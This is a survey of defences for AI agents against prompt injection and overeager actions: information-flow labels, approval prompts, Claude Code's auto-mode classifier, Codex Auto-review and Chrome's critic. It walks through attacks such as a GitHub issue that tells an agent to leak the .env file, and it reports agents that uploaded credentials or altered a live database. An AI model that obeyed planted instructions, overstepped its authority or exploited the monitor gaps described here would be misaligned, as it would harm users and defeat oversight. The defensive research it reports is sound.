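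The context also has a label, which combines the labels of everything the model has read in that run. Nobody can reliably tell which sentence in the context led the model to write something, so the software assumes that all of it did and gives the context's label to whatever the model produces.

The software checks the labels before a tool runs. Costa and colleagues give two basic policies:

- **Trusted action:** A consequential call may run only if the context that led to it is trusted.
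- **Permitted flow:** A call that sends data may run only if everyone who would receive the data is allowed to read it.

The permitted-flow policy doesn't stop an injection from triggering a call, but it limits what the call can leak. A developer can require either policy or both for each tool.

With these checks alone, an agent would be of little use after reading a stranger's email, because its whole context would be untrusted. FIDES therefore hides some data in variables, as in the Dual LLM pattern. If adding an item would make the context's label more restrictive, FIDES stores the item in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name. Other parts of the same tool result can stay visible, so the model might read an email's date but not its body.

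Suppose the user asks the agent to send her three latest emails to a colleague on Slack. The model calls the email tool and receives a variable name, which it passes to the Slack tool. The software inserts the emails into the message just before sending it. The content is untrusted, but the decision to send it came from the user's request alone, so the call passes the trusted-action policy.

If she wants a summary instead, the planner can have a quarantined model write one into a new variable, which is also untrusted. An injection could still make that summary empty or misleading. The planner can also read a variable directly, but the context then takes on the variable's label, which may block later calls.

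Limiting the quarantined model to short answers gives an attacker less to work with. Suppose the user wants the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and add any meeting it finds to her calendar. The planner sends the quarantined model a question about whether the emails contain a request, and the software restricts the answer to yes or no. Only that word enters the planner's context. If the answer is yes, the planner has the quarantined model put the meeting's details into a variable and passes them to the calendar tool. An injection can still produce a false meeting, but a yes or no cannot carry an instruction to forward mail. Because even that one word is untrusted data, the developer has to write a policy that allows answers this short into the context.

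The guarantee covers direct copying of data, but an observer who can see which tools the agent calls, and in what order, might still infer something about the private data that influenced those calls. Costa and colleagues accept this because preventing it would mean forbidding almost any public action after the agent had read something private.

In tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4o and the benchmark's standard attack, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its policy checks turned off, and none with the checks on, after the researchers corrected the benchmark's misjudged cases by hand. Hiding text in variables did not stop every attack, because the planner could still reveal a variable and then follow the injected instructions in it.

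The labels in this test were unusually good because the researchers marked a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack targeted it. A real team doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will target. Microsoft's version for developers treats data from an unlabelled tool as trusted and public, so a forgotten label can create a vulnerability that nobody notices.

### The GitHub issue example

Microsoft shows how these checks work on an agent that sorts issues on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. An issue is a bug report or request, and anyone can open one on a public project. The agent has four tools.

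| Tool | Label on its result | Condition for running |
|---|---|---|
| Read an issue | Untrusted; public if the project is public | None |
| Read a file | Trusted, private | None |
| Post a comment | – | Nothing private in the context |
| Write a file | – | Nothing untrusted in the context |

An attacker opens an issue about a build that fails on macOS and, after the error messages, adds a paragraph disguised as a system message. In it, the attacker claims that the user is a maintainer who has already authorised access to the project's secrets. The attacker then tells the agent to read .env, a file where developers often keep passwords and keys, and to post its contents as a reply without mentioning the instruction. In this example the developer has turned off the hiding of untrusted text, so the labels and checks are the only defences left.

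1. The agent reads the issue. The real bug report and the planted paragraph arrive together and get the same label, so the context is now untrusted and public.
2. The model reads the planted paragraph, and in this example it is fooled.
3. The model asks for the .env file, and the software allows it. The file's contents are private, so the context becomes untrusted and private.
4. The model tries to post a comment that contains the secrets. The comment tool accepts only public contexts, so the software blocks the call before it runs, and nothing appears on GitHub.
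5. The user sees a request for approval that names the tool and the label that caused the block. She can reject the comment or let it through.

If the paragraph had told the agent to overwrite a configuration file, the software would have refused the call because the context was untrusted. Neither outcome depends on the model noticing the attack. With hiding on, which is the default, the main model would have received a variable name instead of the paragraph and worked from the quarantined model's summary. The same checks would still have applied.

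The example also shows how much depends on the developer's choices. The agent can read files so that it can quote relevant code in its replies. Because every file is treated as private, a helpful comment that quotes public code would trigger the same approval request unless the developer labels files individually.

The condition on comments also concerns only secrecy, so a comment recommending a malicious "fix" at the attacker's request would pass because it contains nothing private. The developer could make the comment tool refuse untrusted contexts as well. But every issue is untrusted and commenting on issues is part of the agent's job, so the agent would then need approval for any comment it wrote after reading an issue directly.

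### Tasks that depend on untrusted text

This conflict is the main objection to hard limits. In many useful tasks, the agent has to read outside data before anyone can know what it should do next. Costa and colleagues call a task data-dependent if the tool calls or final response needed to solve it depend on the data. By their count, the share of data-dependent tasks in AgentDojo is 5% for office work, 10% for travel, about 43% for Slack and 44% for banking. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, for example to schedule a payment. FIDES blocks the payment after the agent has read the file, as it was designed to. If Wang and colleagues are right that benchmarks favour tasks fully specified in the request, the data-dependent share is higher in real work.

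CaMeL is stricter because its planner never reads a tool result, so it has to write any alternatives into the program in advance. Foerster and colleagues tested how far this approach can go with agents that operate a computer through its screen and normally look at the screen before every click. Their planner writes a single program with a branch for each situation it can foresee, such as a cookie banner covering the page. As the program runs, a quarantined model answers questions about the screen, and the software follows the branch that matches the answers.

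The programs averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for CaMeL on AgentDojo. On OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, the design kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. This shows that fixed plans can work on a changing screen, but few users would accept such a large loss in performance.

It also left an opening for attackers. Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie banner inside an advertisement, and the quarantined model sent the agent to click on it. The agent was following a branch that its own planner had written, so it broke no control-flow rule. It is also hard to write a policy for clicks. Software can check an email's recipient, but a click has only a position on the screen, which could belong to a harmless button or a malicious link. Hard limits are therefore weakest for agents that work through a screen instead of well-defined tools.

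Another objection is that a single item can restrict a whole run. Microsoft says that once an untrusted issue is in the context, the rest of the run stays untrusted unless the developer explicitly removes it. An agent that read one newsletter in the morning would still need approval to save its work on trusted company files in the afternoon. On AgentDojo's Slack tasks, Costa and colleagues found that an ordinary agent completed 93% with no checks, but only 20% with labels and checks added. FIDES, which also hides untrusted text in variables, completed 48%, recovering less than half of the loss.

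When text is hidden from the main model, a quarantined model has to read it instead. Each question to the quarantined model adds the cost of another model call, and the main model then works from summaries instead of the original text. Keeping long documents out of the main model's context offsets some of this cost, as does using a small quarantined model, such as GPT-4o mini in Microsoft's example.

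### Fewer requests for approval

Defenders of hard limits reply that critics compare them with the wrong alternative. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) point out in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that many products already ask a person before a consequential action. In Visual Studio Code, for example, GitHub's Copilot Chat runs read-only tools without approval but needs it for others. Earlier studies counted a task as failed if a policy blocked any step, and compared the result with an unprotected agent that could take any action. With labels, the software has to ask only when a tool call fails its check.

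Microsoft describes a policy of this kind for an agent that posts in a work chat. The software sends the message if the context is trusted. Otherwise, it looks up the channel's members and sends the message if all of them are already allowed to read its content. If some are not, it asks the user whether to send the message and names those people.

Kolluri and colleagues measure the benefit in two ways. The approval load is the total number of approvals that an agent needed on the tasks it completed. The task completion rate at k, or TCR@k, is the share of all tasks that the agent completed with no more than k approvals each:

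TCR@k = (tasks completed with at most k approvals) / (all tasks)

Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks and completes eight: five without approval, two with one approval each, and one with four approvals. Its approval load is 2 + 4 = 6. Its TCR@0 is 50%, its TCR@1 is 70%, and its rate with unlimited approvals is 80%.

The researchers also built an agent, Prudentia, on FIDES. The FIDES planner isn't given the policies, so it may trigger them needlessly. Prudentia's planner is given the labels and the rules for each tool, so it can look for a way to do the task that needs no approval. Before it reveals a hidden variable, it must state why and list the calls it expects to make afterwards.

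Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of text, which the software then treats as trusted. If an email lists ten tasks that each require a consequential call, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. Prudentia can reveal the text without asking the user if no consequential call will follow.

The paper compares four agents on AgentDojo with several OpenAI models. These are the averages over five runs for the weakest and strongest results.

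| Agent | GPT-4o: approval load | GPT-4o: TCR@0 | GPT-4o: unlimited approvals | GPT-5: approval load | GPT-5: TCR@0 | GPT-5: unlimited approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, asks before every consequential call | 59.4 | 28.0% | 72.2% | 52.0 | 35.1% | 72.3% |
| Same agent with labels and checks | 39.4 | 38.4% | 72.2% | 40.4 | 43.4% | 72.3% |
| FIDES | 7.8 | 50.3% | 56.3% | 41.3 | 57.1% | 78.9% |
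| Prudentia | 23.8 | 42.5% | 61.4% | 7.3 | 72.7% | 80.0% |

The first two rows give the fairest comparison, because the agent completes the same share of tasks in both. Labels alone cut approvals by about a third with GPT-4o and just over a fifth with GPT-5.

Prudentia's result with GPT-5 is much stronger. Across AgentDojo's 97 user tasks, a load of 7.3 means about one approval for every eleven completed tasks, while the ordinary agent needed about three for every four. Prudentia also completed more tasks. But with GPT-4o, it needed more approvals than FIDES and completed fewer tasks without approvals. FIDES's low load with that model is partly misleading, because the measure excludes failed tasks and FIDES failed more tasks than the ordinary agent. Results for two small reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, fall in between. Prudentia cut the ordinary agent's load from about 48 to between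 16 and 19 with these models. The approach seems to need a model that can plan around the rules, and newer models should be better at this.

The researchers also tested Prudentia on WASP, a benchmark for browser agents with simulated versions of the code-sharing site GitLab and the discussion site Reddit. In each of its 84 cases, the user wants the agent to comment on a post or vote for it, and an attacker has planted instructions in the text. The researchers counted an attack as successful even if it only diverted the agent from its task. Depending on the model, attacks on the ordinary agent succeeded 15% to 29% of the time on GitLab and 36% to 61% on Reddit. None succeeded against Prudentia. It never needed approval, while the ordinary agent needed an average of between one and nearly four approvals per task.

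Prudentia completed at least as many tasks as the ordinary agent in every setting. With o3-mini on Reddit, it completed 58% of tasks, while the ordinary agent, often confused by planted text, completed 25%. But WASP is an easy test for a hard limit. An agent can vote for a post without reading it, so Prudentia could leave all the untrusted text hidden.

No people took part in either test. The researchers counted the calls that failed a policy check and assumed a user would approve them on completed tasks. On AgentDojo they also assumed the user would stop every harmful call, so the experiment doesn't show how well approvals work against attacks. Kolluri and colleagues argue that frequent requests make people careless. This is plausible, but they didn't test whether people judge seven requests more carefully than fifty.

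A hurried endorsement could also do more damage than one wrongly approved tool call. If a user endorses a long email without noticing a planted instruction, the software treats the instruction as trusted for the rest of the run. The researchers leave the design of endorsement requests to future work, but suggest that each request show where the data came from and how it is labelled.

The comparison also leaves out agents, such as Claude Code in auto mode, where a model instead of a person reviews the actions. Labels and reviewers catch different errors. An agent that misunderstands a request and deletes the wrong folder can pass every label check, because the request was trusted and no outsider was involved. Kolluri and colleagues therefore say information-flow control can replace human approval as a defence against attacks, but not as a safeguard against the model's own mistakes.

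## The case for reviewing each action before it runs

Labels and policies can keep private data from leaving, but they may still let an agent delete the wrong folder after misreading an honest request. People who favour review want a person or a model to check each action before it happens. Suppose a user has asked her email assistant for a summary, and the assistant is about to forward her password-reset emails to a stranger. A reviewer can refuse this action because it has nothing to do with a summary, without finding the planted instruction or even knowing there was one.

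Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous. The agent may go further than the user would want to finish the task, misjudge what an action will affect, follow a planted instruction, or pursue a goal of its own. Anthropic says it does not currently see the last of these in practice. Blocking a dangerous action works whichever of these caused it. Two incidents at the company involved no attacker. In one, an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub credentials to an internal computing cluster, and in the other, an agent attempted changes to a live database.

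Review also leaves the agent's abilities intact. FIDES blocks an agent from paying a bill it has read in a file, but with review the agent can pay the bill if the reviewer judges that the user asked for the payment.

### Approval by a person

In many products, the user is the reviewer. The software pauses the agent, displays the tool call and waits for a click. The developer doesn't have to train a model or write policies, and an attentive user knows what she meant better than any model does.

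The weakness of approval prompts is their number. Anthropic says that developers using Claude Code must make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, often in the middle of other work. People who see that many harmless requests stop reading them closely, which is known as approval fatigue. Users approved 93% of prompts in Anthropic's figures from early 2026 and 97% in those from August. But they rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval.

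These rates are weaker evidence of carelessness than they seem. Most requests are probably for safe, routine commands, as Anthropic acknowledges, so a perfectly attentive user would approve nearly all of them too. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that the automated reviewer in OpenAI's Codex, which isn't subject to fatigue, approves 99.1% of requests. The comparison with plans is also uneven, because many plan rejections are probably requests for different work, unrelated to safety. In Anthropic's documentation, the option for rejecting a plan is "No, keep planning", and users choose it to tell Claude what to change.

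The steps users take to avoid prompts are more informative. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) run without approval. Anthropic reports that 5% allow every shell command, and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly the same in practice. The share of users with rules for shell commands was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. About 62% of users had turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. OpenAI found similar rules among its own staff.

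Independent research supports this. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?*, then ran a survey in which 107 people answered questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% that they skim them, and 20.6% that they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which the researchers think is probably an underestimate. One interviewee complained that clicking something every ten seconds defeats the point of a faster tool. But about three quarters said they check more carefully when a request would let the agent write, delete or gain higher privileges.

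Even a careful user may not be able to tell from an approval prompt what an action will do. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of permission designs, most approval prompts in products show only a raw command on a single line. A short command can start a long script whose contents the prompt doesn't show. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and finds that weak review by the user contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these cases the user had let actions run without prompts, and in 31 the prompt did not explain the effect on the files, with a few cases involving both.

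### A test with 1,053 people

Anthropic directly tested how well people catch a dangerous command by hiring 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approval did no harm. Anthropic compared the testers' decisions with those of the model that reviews actions in auto mode.

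| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89.0%) | 116 (11.0%) | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both auto mode and a person would have stopped 943 of these commands, only six more than auto mode stopped alone.

The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed level. But 17% is already very low, so fatigue during the session can explain only part of the result.

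The setting may explain some of the rest. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had no data to lose. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% said they were more likely to grant a permission in a controlled or isolated environment, where a bad command does little damage. A tester who approved a dangerous command might have been more careful on her own computer. The study also used only dangerous commands, so it can't show how many harmless ones auto mode would have blocked in the same sessions.

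People did much better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), a preregistered study with no company funding. In the study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading the user's private messages or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had requested. Yan compared three ways of giving permission.

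| Who decides | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked | Requested actions completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant, on every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 94.1% |
| A model, which passes doubtful actions to the participant | 10.0 | 53.9% | 96.9% |
| Rules that the participant wrote beforehand | 10.9 | about 40% | High, with no reliable difference |

The participants had several advantages over Anthropic's testers. They saw at most 18 prompts, and each prompt named the data, recipient or amount in plain language. Unrequested actions made up 39% of the total, and people stay more alert when they have to refuse that often than in real work, where dangerous requests are rare. The actions were also milder, so some approvals were not mistakes. Among participants who decided on every action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it announce publicly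 that the user was travelling.

The model in the second row flagged all seven unrequested actions. Participants then approved 46% of them, so every failure in that group was an action a participant had approved. In the third row, participants set rules to "allow", "ask" or "never" for each type of action, and they chose "ask" for 81% of their rules. When asked, they approved two thirds of the unrequested actions. A reviewer that passes every doubtful action to the user therefore still depends on how carefully the user reads.

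### How auto mode reviews an action

Auto mode, now the default in most Claude Code sessions, is meant to settle doubtful cases without asking the user. Probes check what the agent reads. When the agent then requests a tool call, the software determines whether that call needs review.

1. **Harmless tools and narrow rules:** Tools that can't change anything, such as those that read or search files, run at once. So do actions that the user has specifically allowed, such as running a program that tidies code. Auto mode ignores rules broad enough to allow any Python program, because they would exempt the riskiest commands from review.
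2. **Edits inside the project:** The agent can write and edit files in the project folder without review. The user can inspect these changes later through version control, software that keeps earlier versions of files.
3. **Everything else:** A model called the transcript classifier reviews shell commands, web requests, calls to outside tools, changes to files elsewhere on the computer and work that the agent hands to other agents.

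The classifier works in two stages. In the first, it outputs a single token, yes or no, and is instructed to block when in doubt. An action that passes runs immediately. If the first stage flags an action, the classifier processes the same material again, reasoning step by step before it decides. Most actions pass the first stage, so only a minority need the slower reasoning.

Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and the tool results because that is where an attacker's text would be. Suppose a file contains an instruction to send the project's passwords to an outside address, and the agent tries to follow it. The classifier doesn't receive the file, but it can detect that the user didn't ask for the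 passwords to be sent.

If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123, the classifier lacks the context to tell whether the agent found that ID in a reliable list or made it up. In Anthropic's tests, also giving the classifier the explanations and tool results made it worse at catching overeager actions. Giving it only the tool calls produced the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

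The instructions contain more than twenty rules about what to block, covering destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unknown code or services, and bypassing the checks on shared systems. The classifier compares the action with these rules, then with a short list of exceptions, then with what the user authorised. It treats anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised. For example, a request to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work in a code project) does not authorise the agent to delete every matching branch on the shared server, because the user may have meant only the branches on her own computer.

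If the classifier blocks an action, the software returns the refusal and its reason to the agent as a tool result, with an instruction to look for a safer way and not try to get around the block. In the branches example, the agent could delete only the local ones or ask the user which she meant. Anthropic calls this deny-and-continue. A false alarm usually leads to one retry instead of ending the task, so the designers can block more often than they could if each refusal interrupted the user. After three refusals in a row or twenty in a session, the software hands control to the user, or ends the run if nobody is there to answer.

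Anthropic later added actions that the classifier should refuse even if the user asks for them, such as sending code or secrets to an outside party. The user has to leave auto mode or run the command herself to do these things. This category is not a hard limit like a FIDES policy, because a model still decides which actions belong in it. Claude Code also has ordinary deny rules, which block actions in every mode. When Anthropic's server handles the review and returns no verdict, Claude Code denies the action.

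### Auto mode's error rates

In March 2026, Anthropic published results for each stage on three sets of actions: those from its employees' ordinary work, real cases in which an agent had overstepped, and generated attempts to send data outside.

| Stage | False positives, ordinary work (10,000 actions) | False negatives, real oversteps (52 actions) | False negatives, generated data leaks (1,000 actions) |
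|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms, or roughly 810 in 10,000 harmless actions. But it also lets through about two and a half times the share of real oversteps, and raises the number of missed generated leaks from 18 to 57 in 1,000. Anthropic found that when the classifier missed real oversteps, it had usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. The company says it found no change to the instructions that fixed this without drawbacks that outweighed the benefit.

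The 17% miss rate, which Anthropic calls "the honest number", comes from about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly lie between 9% and 30%. The cases came from actions that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards, so they exclude oversteps that nobody noticed. The 1,000 generated cases give a more precise estimate, but they test a narrower and more artificial problem.

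These figures describe the launch version, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. By late November 2026, the classifier used Claude Sonnet 5 by default. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks testing auto mode by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo then retested the classifier, partly on attacks it had withheld from Anthropic. The revised classifier caught about half of the withheld attacks that the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the earlier version had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement on withheld attacks suggests that Anthropic did more than patch the examples it had seen.

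Auto mode did much worse in a test outside Anthropic's own programme. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports results on AmPermBench, a set of 128 deliberately ambiguous requests. In that test, 81.0% of the actions that should have been blocked went ahead, and the classifier stopped 31.9% of the harmless actions it reviewed. The researchers attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17% to the unusual workload and do not claim that the company's figure is wrong. They ran the test in April 2026, before the change to Sonnet 5. Still, users often make vague requests, and a team can't assume that an error rate from one company's engineers will hold for its own staff.

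### Evidence from real sessions

Anthropic also compared auto mode with manual approval in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts whose owners had agreed to let it use their data. A model graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10. One measured harm, from overwriting a scratch file (0) through deleting rows from a live database (7) to leaking a company's entire source code (10). The other measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

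Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of level 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The share was also lower in auto mode at every other level of harm Anthropic tested.

This comparison avoids the artificial setting of the tester study but has other problems. Users chose their own mode, and those who wanted to approve each step may have been working on riskier systems. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode than in manual mode, the share with serious harm would be lower in auto mode even if auto mode prevented no harm. A model did the grading, so any systematic error in its judgement of harm or of the user's wishes would affect the result. Anthropic does not report any human check of the grades.

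Nearly all the favourable evidence comes from Anthropic, which sells the product and designed or paid for the tester study, the analysis of sessions and the Trajectory Labs evaluation. But OpenAI's experience and the survey by Salerno and colleagues also support the finding that people are poor at repeated approvals. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people, but points out that it missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the tester study. That is far too many by the standard he applies to filters.

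### Review at the edge of a sandbox

OpenAI's Auto-review for Codex checks only the actions that Codex's sandbox would block. The sandbox is a restricted environment in which Codex can read files, edit those in a chosen folder and run local commands without approval, but can't use the network. Before an action outside the sandbox runs, a separate agent considers the user's intent, the security policy and the likely effects, then approves or refuses it.

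Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the result with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI.

| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Reviewed and approved | 713 |
| Refused, after which Codex found a safer way | 4 |
| Refused, after which Codex stopped and asked the user | 3 |

With manual approval, the user would have faced 720 interruptions instead of 3. Most of this reduction comes from the sandbox, which removes about 93% of actions from review before any model judges them. A team whose agent constantly needs the network would see a smaller benefit.

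On artificial tests, Auto-review refused 90.3% of overeager actions. It also refused 99.3% of actions caused by prompt injection in three serious categories: running an attacker's code, exposing secrets and uploading data. That rate falls to 90.2% when deletions and tampering with data are included, although OpenAI says that most of the extra misses were not serious. In the Trajectory Labs evaluation, a later version of Auto-review reduced successful attacks by only about 70%. The two evaluations used different scenarios and counted results differently, but the gap is a reason not to treat a developer's own detection rate as a forecast of protection. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that Auto-review guarantees nothing and that their testers found cases in which it wrongly approved commands.

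### Chrome's critic and origin sets

A browser agent is harder to review than a coding agent because it constantly reads pages written by strangers and acts in a browser where the user may be logged in to a bank. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes how Google addresses this for the version of Gemini that operates Chrome.

The main model reads the page and proposes an action. A second Gemini model, the User Alignment Critic, then judges whether the action serves the user's goal. The critic receives only a description of the proposed action. Like Claude Code's classifier, it does not see the untrusted text, so instructions on a web page can't reach it directly. If the critic vetoes an action, it sends feedback to the main model, which makes a new plan. After repeated failures, the main model can return control to the user. Parker says the design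 draws partly on the Dual LLM pattern and CaMeL. Unlike CaMeL's planner, Chrome's main model reads the untrusted page, so it can respond to what it finds there.

The critic has less context than the main model, but its task is simpler. If the user wants a T-shirt and the main model proposes to add one to the shopping cart, the critic can approve this without reading the shop's product reviews. It would have more trouble with a choice that depends on the page, such as which of two similar buttons completes the order.

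Google's second measure, Agent Origin Sets, limits which websites the agent can use during a task. An origin is, roughly, one website. For each task, the design keeps two lists:

- **Read-only origins:** The agent can read content from these sites but can't click or type on them.
- **Read-writable origins:** The agent can both read these sites and act on them.

If the user wants a recipe's ingredients added to her shopping cart, the recipe site could be read-only and the supermarket site read-writable. An instruction planted in the recipe could still make the agent order the wrong food, but it should not be able to send the agent to the user's bank, because the bank is on neither the read-only nor the read-writable list. The browser can also withhold content from unlisted sites, including advertisements inside a listed page.

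The main model can propose a new site, but Chrome opens it only if a variant of the critic judges it relevant to the task. This variant is never given untrusted web content. Agent Origin Sets therefore combine review with a hard limit, since the browser enforces a boundary that a model chooses. The boundary is useful for an agent that works through the screen. Software can't easily determine what a click at a given position will do, as Foerster and colleagues found, but the browser can identify which website will receive it.

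Google first released a simpler version that tracks only the read-writable sites, to see how the limits affected real tasks. To prevent leaks, ordinary code also blocks any web address the model writes itself unless it is a known public one. A separate classifier checks each page for injections while the main model works.

Parker gives no error rates for any of these measures, so nobody outside Google can compare the critic with auto mode or Auto-review. Google tests the whole system with automatically generated malicious sites and offers outside researchers up to $20,000 for showing a breach of its security boundaries.

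Chrome still asks the user before the most serious steps. It requires confirmation before the agent opens a site listed as sensitive, such as a bank or medical portal, or signs in with a saved password. The agent also tries to pause before it buys something or sends a message. These requests should be rare enough for people to read, and a purchase is easier to judge than a line of code. Anthropic similarly advises users of auto mode to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

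## How much delay and expense defences add

Published measurements of overhead vary widely. Some filters made an agent's runs shorter, while in one test of CaMeL runs took fourteen times as long. The defences differ a great deal, but part of this variation comes from how researchers measured them. They used different models, some tested only under attack, and some didn't count the tokens the defence used.

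### Delay under attack

In *AttriGuard*, He, Zhu and colleagues (2026) timed eleven defences, including their own. AttriGuard checks a tool call by rerunning the agent's last step. First, a language model rewrites the outside text in the context to read less like an instruction. For example, a line telling the reader to send a report becomes a statement that the text calls for a report. The software then prompts the agent for its next step using the rewritten text, with the agent's earlier actions unchanged.

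If the second run makes the same tool call with the same inputs, the software carries it out. If the second run doesn't use that tool, the software blocks the call, because planted text probably caused it. If the tool matches but the inputs differ, an LLM judge compares the calls with the user's request. Most steps therefore need at least two extra model calls, one to rewrite and one for the second run.

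The researchers tested on AgentDojo with planted text that names the tool and inputs the attacker wants. The table shows some of the results with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The last column is the average time per run divided by the share of user tasks the agent completed.

| Defence | Seconds per run | Multiple of undefended time | User tasks completed | Attack success rate | Seconds per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
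| None | 11.5 | 1.0 | 33.2% | 32.9% | 35 |
| PIGuard (guard model) | 6.7 | 0.6 | 11.0% | 1.8% | 61 |
| Spotlighting (marks on untrusted text) | 12.6 | 1.1 | 29.5% | 35.9% | 43 |
| PromptArmor (an LLM removes suspected instructions) | 21.1 | 1.8 | 50.5% | 0.7% | 42 |
| AttriGuard | 32.4 | 2.8 | 52.8% | 0% | 61 |
| IPIGuard (plans the order of tool calls in advance) | 102.9 | 9.0 | 59.6% | 4.9% | 173 |
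| CaMeL | 165.5 | 14.4 | 42.2% | 0% | 392 |

He and colleagues measured a slowdown of at least 10 times in only one of their four tests of CaMeL and IPIGuard, although they describe both as one to two orders of magnitude (10 to 100 times) slower than an undefended agent. With Llama 3.3 70B, the other model they timed, CaMeL took 7.4 times as long as an undefended agent and IPIGuard took 3.6 times as long. AttriGuard took just under three times as long with either model.

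PIGuard was the fastest defence in the table and cut the average run time by more than 40%. Such savings come from shorter contexts, according to He and colleagues. But the agent completed only a third as many tasks as it did with no defence, presumably because the filter withheld text the agent needed. Per completed task, PIGuard took as long as AttriGuard.

An attack can also make a defence's added delay and expense look smaller, because an undefended agent that follows the injected instructions spends time and tokens on the attacker's task as well as the user's. AttriGuard doubled the main agent's token use with Llama but added only 7% with Gemini, against which this attack succeeded more often.

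Those token counts cover only the main agent. AttriGuard also uses GPT-4.1 mini for rewriting and judging, but the published table omits those tokens. PromptArmor appears to save 46% of input tokens on Gemini for the same reason. Its main agent processes less text, but the count excludes the second model, which processes all the tool results. The delay figures are more trustworthy because they include the extra calls.

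### Delay on ordinary tasks

Most tasks in a product involve no attack, so a team needs to know how much overhead a defence adds to harmless work. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *AgentSentry*, using Qwen3-Max on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks. The AgentSentry defence raised the average time per task from 17.09 to 37.95 seconds (2.2 times) and average token use from 4,654 to 11,698 (2.5 times). The token counts include the defence's own calls.

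AgentSentry also re-runs the agent, but after each tool result. One of these runs replaces the user's request with a fixed question about whether any of the outside text is meant to direct the agent. If the model finds such passages, AgentSentry removes them and checks whether the agent still proposes the same action. If not, the agent continues from the cleaned text.

AgentSentry's design allows for four runs at each tool result, but the agent has already made one of them, and AgentSentry can reuse earlier answers if there is nothing to cut. This should leave about one extra call per tool result on a harmless task, which is consistent with the measurements. The undefended agent made 4.49 model calls per task, roughly 3.5 that led to tool results and one for the final answer, and AgentSentry added 3.55 calls. Each extra call added about 5.9 seconds.

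Under attack, AgentSentry raised the average time from 26.37 to 50.10 seconds, a factor of 1.9. Stopping an attack early can save some of the time the defence uses, which may explain why this factor is lower than the 2.2 for ordinary tasks. But the difference may have other causes, because the attacked runs all came from the Workspace suite, while the ordinary tasks came from all four suites.

Zhang and colleagues also timed AttriGuard on these attacked tasks. It took 53.17 seconds, twice the undefended time, compared with nearly three times in its designers' own test. The two tests used the same benchmark but different models, attack text and selections of tasks.

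*Think Twice Before You Act* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the overhead of Tool-Guard, a defence against a different attack, in which the attacker hides instructions in a tool's description. The agent reads the description even if it never uses the tool. Tool-Guard puts suspect tools in a separate group and asks the agent to plan with each group in turn, so that a description in one group can't affect how the agent uses tools in the other. A model then checks whether the proposed call fits the task and whether its inputs came from the user or an earlier result.

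Across all of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, a GPT-4o mini agent used 0.84 million tokens with no defence and 1.22 million with Tool-Guard. Repeating the user's request after each tool result raised the total to 2.98 million. Progent and DRIFT, which generate a security policy for the task and enforce it on the agent's tool calls, brought it to 3.07 million and 3.45 million respectively.

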